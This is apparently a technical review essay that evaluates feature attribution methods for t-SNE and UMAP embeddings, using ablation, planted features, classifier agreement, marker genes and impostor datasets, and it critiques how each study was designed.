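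Researchers can also disagree about which features are correct. The first cluster differs from the second in eight features, four shifted in the first and four shifted in the second. All eight separate the two clusters, but Meneses and colleagues count only the four shifted in the first cluster as correct for it. Scicluna and colleagues used a different standard. In their simulations, each cluster had its own small set of shifted features, except for one cluster with none. Their t-SNE gradients gave the planted features significantly higher average scores even in that cluster, and they count this as a success. That seems reasonable, since the cluster is separate only because the others were shifted away from it. So even with planted features, the correct scores depend on whether the user wants to know what is unusual about a cluster or what separates it from the others.

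In another test, Meneses and colleagues embedded two interlocked rings in three dimensions, one in the $xy$ plane and the other in the $xz$ plane. FADEx rarely ranked $z$ among the top two features for the first ring, or $y$ for the second. ClusterShapley made more mistakes, particularly in the centre of the plot. But if the first ring lies at $z = 0$, FADEx's score for $z$ is zero there by definition. The arrows FADEx draws from the Jacobian are better evidence because they don't include the feature's value, and they also showed $y$ acting mainly on the first ring and $z$ on the second.

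A harder test would include features that separate the clusters without varying inside them, and noisy features that don't separate them. The derivatives of t-SNE would probably fail this test, since they assign almost no importance to a marker gene that is constant within each cluster.

### Removing features and running t-SNE again

An ablation test can check a ranking of features without a planted answer. If the ranking is right, corrupting the top features should change the plot more than corrupting other features. Scicluna and colleagues converted 10,000 MNIST digits to principal components and ran t-SNE from ten random seeds. They corrupted between 2 and 18 per cent of the components, ran t-SNE again, and averaged the results across these percentages.

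They used three measures of how much of the old layout survived. The rank correlation between pairwise distances in the two plots measures how well the overall arrangement is preserved. The adjusted Rand index compares the clusters that k-means finds in each plot, and is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they agree only by chance. The third measure is the share of its ten nearest neighbours that each point keeps. Lower values mean that the ranking found features that matter more to the layout.

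| What they corrupted | Measure | Gradient ranking | Closest other ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different components for each digit | Neighbours kept | 0.20 ± 0.002 | 0.28 ± 0.004 |
| Different components for each digit | Adjusted Rand index | 0.36 ± 0.024 | 0.38 ± 0.013 |
| Different components for each digit | Rank correlation of distances | 0.35 ± 0.036 | 0.32 ± 0.051 |
| Different components for each class | Neighbours kept | 0.49 ± 0.003 | 0.50 ± 0.002 |
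| Different components for each class | Rank correlation of distances | 0.49 ± 0.099 | 0.50 ± 0.066 |

The gradients clearly beat random selection. When Scicluna and colleagues removed the same components from every digit, the gradients also matched or beat the Laplace score, an older measure that favours features whose values differ little between neighbours.

The gradient ranking's strongest competitor was a much simpler ranking, by the size of each component's value alone. It did slightly better in the third row, even though the gradient ranking in the first three rows also uses that size, multiplying it by the gradient. A large value means that the digit is far from average in that direction, so changing it is bound to alter many distances. The gradient ranking's clearest advantage is in preserving neighbours, which is consistent with the gradient describing small movements.

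Scicluna and colleagues corrupted a component by replacing its selected values with the average of those values. Suppose a component is near 0 for one digit class and near 5 for another, and the ranking selects it only for the second class. Every digit in that class then gets a value of about 5, which removes the variation within the class but leaves the gap between the classes unchanged. Shuffling the selected values, which they also tried, leaves the gap in place too. The class-level test may therefore miss features that are important because they separate classes.

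### Separating a feature's effect from the rerun

Running t-SNE again can change the layout even if the data stay the same. Let $A$ be any measure of agreement between two layouts, $Y$ the original layout, $Y'$ a rerun on the same data, and $Y_{-k}$ a run without the top $k$ features. The effect of those features is then

$$A(Y, Y') - A(Y, Y_{-k}).$$

If two runs on unchanged data agreed at 0.60, a value of 0.35 after corruption would mean a loss of 0.25, not 0.65. Random corruption is a fair baseline for comparing rankings because it involves the same rerun, but it doesn't show how much of the change comes from the rerun. The problem is worst for the overall arrangement, where the spread of the rank correlation in the top half of the table is about 15 times that of the share of neighbours kept.

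Using the same seed wouldn't fully solve this. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that any two layouts t-SNE can produce for a given number of points can also come from two nearly identical datasets. The squared distances in the two datasets can differ by less than 1 per cent, or by any smaller margin. The cause is that t-SNE ignores a constant $C$ added to every squared distance:

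$$\frac{e^{-(d_{ij}^2 + C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-(d_{ik}^2 + C)/2\sigma_i^2}} = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}.$$

The clinic's patient has neighbours at squared distances of 1, 2 and 3. If the squared distances were 101, 102 and 103 instead, the neighbours would have the same probabilities as before, although the furthest would be only 1 per cent further away than the nearest. Changing each squared distance by 1 per cent could then reverse the neighbours' order and produce a different plot.

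Distances in data with thousands of features are often this close to equal. The theorem relies on specially constructed datasets, so removing a few genes won't usually have such a drastic effect. Still, a large change in the layout doesn't prove that the removed genes mattered much. A small change doesn't prove that they didn't, because a duplicate feature left in the data can keep a cluster together.

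### Ablation scored by digit class

Meneses and colleagues used ablation to compare FADEx with three other methods, on a 10 per cent sample of 5,620 handwritten digits with 64 pixels each. They removed the 15 pixels that each method ranked highest for the digit 0 and measured how well the zeros still formed a cluster. Their measure was the silhouette score, which for a single point is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)},$$

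where $a$ is the average distance to the other points in its group and $b$ is the average distance to the points in the nearest other group. A point with $a = 1$ and $b = 5$ scores 0.8. If an ablation brings the other group closer, so that $b = 2$, the score falls to 0.5.

In the UMAP plots, removing the pixels chosen by FADEx or ClusterShapley lowered the score substantially and moved many zeros towards other digits. Removing those chosen by LXDR had a much smaller effect. In the t-SNE plots, removing the pixels chosen by FADEx or ClusterShapley also had a larger effect than removing those chosen using Corbugy and colleagues' gradients.

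A longer version of the test removed between 1 and 15 features and added a random baseline. In all four groups tested, two digit classes and two groups of skin-disease patients, removing the features FADEx chose did more damage than removing random ones. The curves for t-SNE were noisier, which Meneses and colleagues attribute to rerunning it after every removal. They also found that removing many features could reorganise the whole layout and make the score rise again, so they consider the results for small and moderate numbers the most informative. Fifteen features are 23 per cent of a digit's pixels and 44 per cent of the skin-disease measurements, so the main comparison falls at the less informative end.

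The silhouette score also reintroduces labels, because its groups are the digit classes. A feature could determine where each zero lies within its cluster, or move all the zeros across the plot together, and hardly affect the score. The test therefore measures whether the top-ranked pixels are the ones that separate zeros from other digits. ClusterShapley has an advantage here because it receives the groups as input. FADEx did about as well without them, which is the most impressive result of the comparison. The gradients are at a disadvantage because they describe small movements. Scoring by the share of neighbours kept would have needed no labels.

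FADEx may also have benefited from favouring dark pixels. If removing a pixel means making it blank, removing a dark one changes the image more than removing a light one. Ranking features by their value was a strong competitor in Scicluna and colleagues' test, and using the same control here would show how much of FADEx's lead comes from this preference.

### Agreement with a classifier

Jung and colleagues compared attributions for a t-SNE plot of 64-pixel digits with those for two classifiers trained on the digit labels. One was a random forest (96.88 per cent accuracy), whose scores measure how much each pixel helps its trees sort the digits. The other was a neural network (98.96 per cent accuracy), explained with Integrated Gradients. The table shows the average correlation per image for both versions of MEDALLION and for two methods based on local linear models.

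| Classifier and type of correlation | Plain encoder | MEDAL encoder | BIR | LIMEADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, Pearson | 0.377 | 0.342 | −0.010 | −0.016 |
| Neural network, Spearman | 0.314 | 0.307 | 0.028 | 0.008 |
| Random forest, Pearson | 0.355 | 0.291 | 0.114 | 0.040 |
| Random forest, Spearman | 0.509 | 0.483 | 0.230 | 0.113 |

Both versions of MEDALLION agree with the classifiers far better than the other methods do, and the correlations are similar for training and test images. The plain encoder has the higher value in every row, so MEDAL's decoder didn't help.

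Part of MEDALLION's lead may come from using Integrated Gradients on both sides of the comparison. The formula multiplies an average slope by the difference between the pixel and its baseline, so attributions from two unrelated networks share that second factor when the image and baseline are the same. For example, suppose four pixels have values 0, 0, 1 and 1, the baseline is zero, and the two networks have average slopes of (3, 1, 2, 1) and (1, 3, 1, 2). The slopes have a correlation of −0.82, but multiplying them by the pixel values gives (0, 0, 2, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 2), which have a correlation of 0.64.

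BIR and LIMEADE return slopes that are not multiplied by the pixel values, so the comparison would have been fairer if their coefficients had been multiplied by those values first. Both methods also set many coefficients to exactly zero, which lowers their correlation with scores spread over all 64 pixels.

An embedding need not use the same pixels as a classifier. A classifier needs only the pixels that tell digits apart, and can ignore whether a 1 is upright or slanted. t-SNE uses no labels and works from distances that include every pixel, so slant may determine where a 1 lies within its cluster. A faithful attribution would then highlight pixels that show slant, and its correlation with the classifier's attribution would fall. High agreement is a good sign when the attribution is meant to explain what separates the digit clusters, but could count against it when it is meant to explain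 a single point's position.

It is also unclear how high the correlation could reasonably be. The two classifiers do the same task, so the correlation between their attributions would be a useful reference, but the comparison doesn't include it.

### The method labelled BIR

The name BIR originally referred only to the method in *BIR* (Marion, Bibal and Frénay, 2019), which searches for the best rotation of a multidimensional scaling plot. That method gives one set of weights for the whole plot and doesn't create or place new points.

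Jung and colleagues, however, cite Bibal and colleagues' 2020 adaptation of LIME and describe BIR as a local surrogate method. In that adaptation, BIR is only the last step, applied after the program has created new points and placed them in the frozen plot.

The column labelled BIR therefore represents LIME for t-SNE, not the original rotation method. Jung and colleagues ran existing Python code for it but don't say whether the code covered all the steps or only the rotation. If it covered only the rotation, the near-zero correlations would show little about the full method. They reimplemented Zikry and Allen's LIMEADE from its published description, so its low scores could also be partly due to the reimplementation.

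### Conflicting reports on t-SNE gradients

Jung and colleagues also reimplemented the gradient method of Corbugy and colleagues. The calculation took 14 hours and returned scores near zero everywhere, so they left the method out of the comparison. Meneses and colleagues, by contrast, list the same method as fast.

Some of the conflict comes from what each group timed. Meneses and colleagues report the time to explain a single point, which was 2.1 seconds in a set of 5,000 MNIST images, or about three hours for the whole set. In a set of 2,000 molecules with 166 features, a point took only 0.28 seconds, or nine minutes for the whole set. At 2.1 seconds per point, 14 hours would be enough for 24,000 explanations. Unless Jung and colleagues had a very large set of digits, their version was probably much less efficient.

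(FADEx's own speed advantage is also smaller than its description suggests. Meneses and colleagues call it nearly ten times as fast as the other three methods. For the MNIST images it took 0.46 seconds per point, which is 4.6 times as fast as the gradients, and for the breast tumours the two took the same time.)

The near-zero scores are harder to explain. Small scores alone would not be a problem, because correlations don't depend on scale. t-SNE's derivatives can be tiny for a feature that separates compact clusters, but features that vary between close neighbours should still get a score. Scicluna and colleagues, and later Zabel and colleagues, computed closely related derivatives and got usable rankings. The most likely cause is therefore a numerical problem in the reimplementation. One could check this by slightly changing one feature of one point, letting that point settle while the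 others stay fixed, and comparing its movement with the computed derivative.

### Known mutations and marker genes

Biology provides partial answers to compare with. On the SARS-CoV-2 genomes, the gradients of Scicluna and colleagues placed 229 of 267 known marker mutations in the top tenth of scores. A random tenth of the mutations would include about 27 markers, so the scores are informative. A simple count of mutations did better, and both methods missed 13 markers. The gradients also gave high scores to 24 of 25 positions that an earlier study had identified as defining the virus's evolutionary groups.

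Marker mutations are markers largely because they are common in their lineage, so ranking mutations by their counts in that lineage recovers the markers almost by definition. Recovering them shows that an attribution method's ranking is sensible, but not that it adds anything to the counts.

Jung and colleagues ran a similar check on immune cells from a cancer study. The ten highest-scoring genes included the well-known markers *CD79B* and *MS4A1* for B cells, and *NKG7* and *GNLY* for natural killer cells, even though natural killer cells had no distinct region in the t-SNE plot. Jung and colleagues conclude that the embedding retains the information in these genes. However, marker genes are highly active in their cell type, and Integrated Gradients tends to give higher scores to highly active genes when all genes are silent in the baseline. Natural killer markers might therefore rank high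 whether or not they affect the plot. A simple control would have been to rank the genes by their average activity in each cell type.

Jung and colleagues' other dataset has about 23,800 cells from the mouse cortex, in 133 types that they grouped into 18 broader ones. The top genes matched the known markers for two types of neuron, L6b and Pvalb, and for oligodendrocytes, which insulate nerve fibres. For astrocytes, a common type of support cell, the top ten genes included no consistent markers. The scores for astrocytes were so low that the researchers had to combine the genes' ranks instead of their scores.

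Astrocytes have well-established marker genes, so the failure must come from the plot, the network or the attribution. Jung and colleagues suggest the plot is the cause, because MEDAL's decoder reconstructed astrocytes worse than oligodendrocytes. They advise caution in using these attributions to label cells.

That advice is sensible, but it makes the method hard to refute, because finding known markers counts as support for the attributions, while failing to find them is explained as a fault of the plot. Reporting the share of known markers found for all 18 cell types alongside the reconstruction errors would be more convincing. If markers were missing mainly where the errors were high, the errors would be a useful warning for cell types whose markers are not yet known.

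### Agreement between reduction methods

Meneses and colleagues used FADEx to explain four embeddings of 2,000 dry beans, each described by 16 measurements of its shape. Two of the embeddings came from t-SNE and UMAP. The others came from Isomap, which preserves distances along a curved surface, and locally linear embedding (LLE), which preserves how each point can be written as a mixture of its neighbours. The average rank correlation between the explanations for two embeddings ranged from 0.649 for t-SNE and LLE to 0.842 for t-SNE and UMAP. Meneses and colleagues suggest that similar features matter across the methods, and they ask whether this holds for other datasets.

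The agreement may come from the data and from FADEx more than from the embeddings. FADEx uses the same neighbours, weights and feature values in all four cases, and only the positions in the plot differ. Suppose a point's neighbours all lie along one line in the original data, in a direction $u$. Then for any layout the estimated Jacobian has the form

$$\hat J = c\,u^\top,$$

where the vector $c$ depends on the layout and the penalty. The only direction it can find is $u$, so the scores are $\phi_j = \lvert u_j x_j\rvert$. If $u = (0.8, 0.6)$ and both features have the value 1, the scores are 0.8 and 0.6 for t-SNE, for UMAP and even for randomly scattered dots.

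Real neighbours don't lie exactly on a line, but many of the bean measurements describe the same outline, so the beans probably vary mainly in a few directions. A useful control would be to shuffle the positions in a plot among the points and run FADEx again. If the explanations of the shuffled plot still had a correlation of 0.6 with the originals, we could learn almost nothing about t-SNE and LLE from a correlation of 0.65 between their explanations.

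### Explaining a cluster that is an artefact

These tests compare an attribution with the plot or with what people already know, but they don't check whether the plot itself is right. Scicluna and colleagues warn that attributions reflect real structure only as far as the embedding does, and they recommend measuring an embedding's quality before explaining it.

A convincing t-SNE plot can be misleading. For any dataset with clusters, Bergam and colleagues can construct an "impostor" with much weaker clusters and exactly the same possible t-SNE layouts, at every perplexity. One simple way to do this is to add a separate feature for each point, equal to $\sqrt{C/2}$ for that point and 0 for all the others. This adds $C$ to the squared distance between every two points, which has no effect on the possible t-SNE layouts.

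Suppose the point with a silhouette score of 0.8 is at distance 1 from every other point in its cluster and 5 from every point in the other cluster. With $C = 1{,}000$, these distances become 31.6 and 32.0, and the score in the original data falls to about 0.01. The t-SNE plot and its derivatives with respect to the original features stay the same, because the constant cancels when the probabilities are computed. An analyst would get the same clusters and gene scores from both datasets, and neither the plot nor the scores would show that the clusters barely exist in one of them.

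Bergam and colleagues also built an impostor dataset for 2,638 blood cells. Its t-SNE plot was almost indistinguishable from the real data's, and UMAP gave similar clusters for both datasets but arranged them differently. Reducing the data with PCA first, as many analysts do, makes the invariance inexact, but in simulations, datasets with very different cluster strengths still produced similar plots.

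The impostor keeps every point's neighbours in the same order, so its plot exaggerates clusters but doesn't invent them. The problem is worse for data with almost no structure. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points whose squared distances were all within 1 per cent of one another, and found that small changes to those distances produced very different layouts. An attribution method would still return features for any clusters in such a plot. If 10,000 genes are pure noise, about 100 will differ between two arbitrary groups of cells at the 1 per cent significance level. There will usually be more if the groups come from a plot of the same noise.

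t-SNE can also hide structure. In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds apart while t-SNE mixed them with the rest. An attribution could correctly explain why a fraudulent transaction lies among ordinary ones and never mention the features that make it suspicious.

The cause of a point's position in the plot is sometimes a different row of the data. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two clusters with 2,000 features and added one point at the average of all 400. The new point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot. Scores for each point's own features can't reveal that the added point caused this. UMAP was less sensitive to a single added point.

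In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 papers and interviewed 12 practitioners and eight specialists. They found that analysts often use t-SNE and UMAP plots to judge distances between clusters, which the plots don't preserve faithfully. They think the main cause is practitioners' limited knowledge of the methods, and suggest, with some reluctance, letting software choose the method. They also cite a user study in which t-SNE and UMAP were the most effective methods for identifying clusters but poor for comparing distances or densities.

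Attribution can make this misuse look more rigorous. Integrated Gradients can divide the distance between two clusters in a plot among thousands of genes, with scores that add up to that distance. But if the distance in the plot doesn't reflect the distance in the data, the scores don't either.

Attributions can also help expose an artefact. Jung and colleagues found two handwritten 1s among the 2s, and the highest-scoring pixels were typical of a 2. Meneses and colleagues used FADEx to explain a t-SNE plot of 1,000 photographs of cats and dogs, in which a few small clusters contained both animals. FADEx highlighted the wire fences and grids that took up much of the pictures in those clusters. Someone could test that explanation directly by editing the fence out of a photograph, recomputing its features and checking whether the photograph then lands among others of the same animal.
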